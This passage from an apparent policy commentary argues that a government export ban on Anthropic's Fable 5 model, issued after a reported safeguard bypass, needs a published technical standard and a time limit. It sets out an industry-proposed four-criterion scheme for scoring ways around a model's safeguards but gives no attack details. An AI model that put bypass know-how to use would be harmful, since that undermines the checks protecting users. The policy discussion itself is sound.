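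There is also a reasonable argument for secrecy, since a detailed public explanation could show attackers what to try. But that doesn't justify keeping the details from Anthropic, the one company that could repair the safeguard. Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence and that it had to infer which report prompted the order.

However, a developer can't follow a standard that nobody has written down. Even after Bloomberg published the letter, Google or OpenAI could not have learned from it how strong their own safeguards had to be. Customers also had no warning. A hospital that had moved its software checks to Fable 5 on Wednesday would have lost the tool on Friday night, even if all its staff were American.

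Without a standard, it is also hard to tell whether the order was motivated by security or by a grudge. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export ban, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, and they may have known something they couldn't disclose. A published test would have let them show that they were treating Anthropic like any other company.

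Writing one is feasible. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical parameters, using a holding category that already exists for new technologies. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring any way around a model's safeguards on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
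- how easily other people could find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on at least the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. A technique that worked on the first try for any attack and was already online would score high on all four. The proposal's obvious weakness is that the companies it would restrain are drafting it. It also doesn't yet specify what score should trigger a government order.

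Discretion is easiest to defend in the first few days, when officials know little and a mistake in either direction could be harmful, and much harder to defend by the third week. Congress could allow an emergency letter but make it expire after, say, 14 days unless the department gave the developer its evidence and showed that the model met a published test. A judge could examine classified evidence in private. Under such a rule, the ban on Fable 5 would have ended by June 26 unless the department had explained why it should continue.

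Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument days before the letter arrived and asked for protection against political favouritism. Kessler told the House committee he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. He is right that a bad rule can be worse than none, particularly if it sets a number that is outdated within a year. But a public rule doesn't have to be slow once officials have decided what it should cover. The November rule on chips took effect four days after BIS released it.
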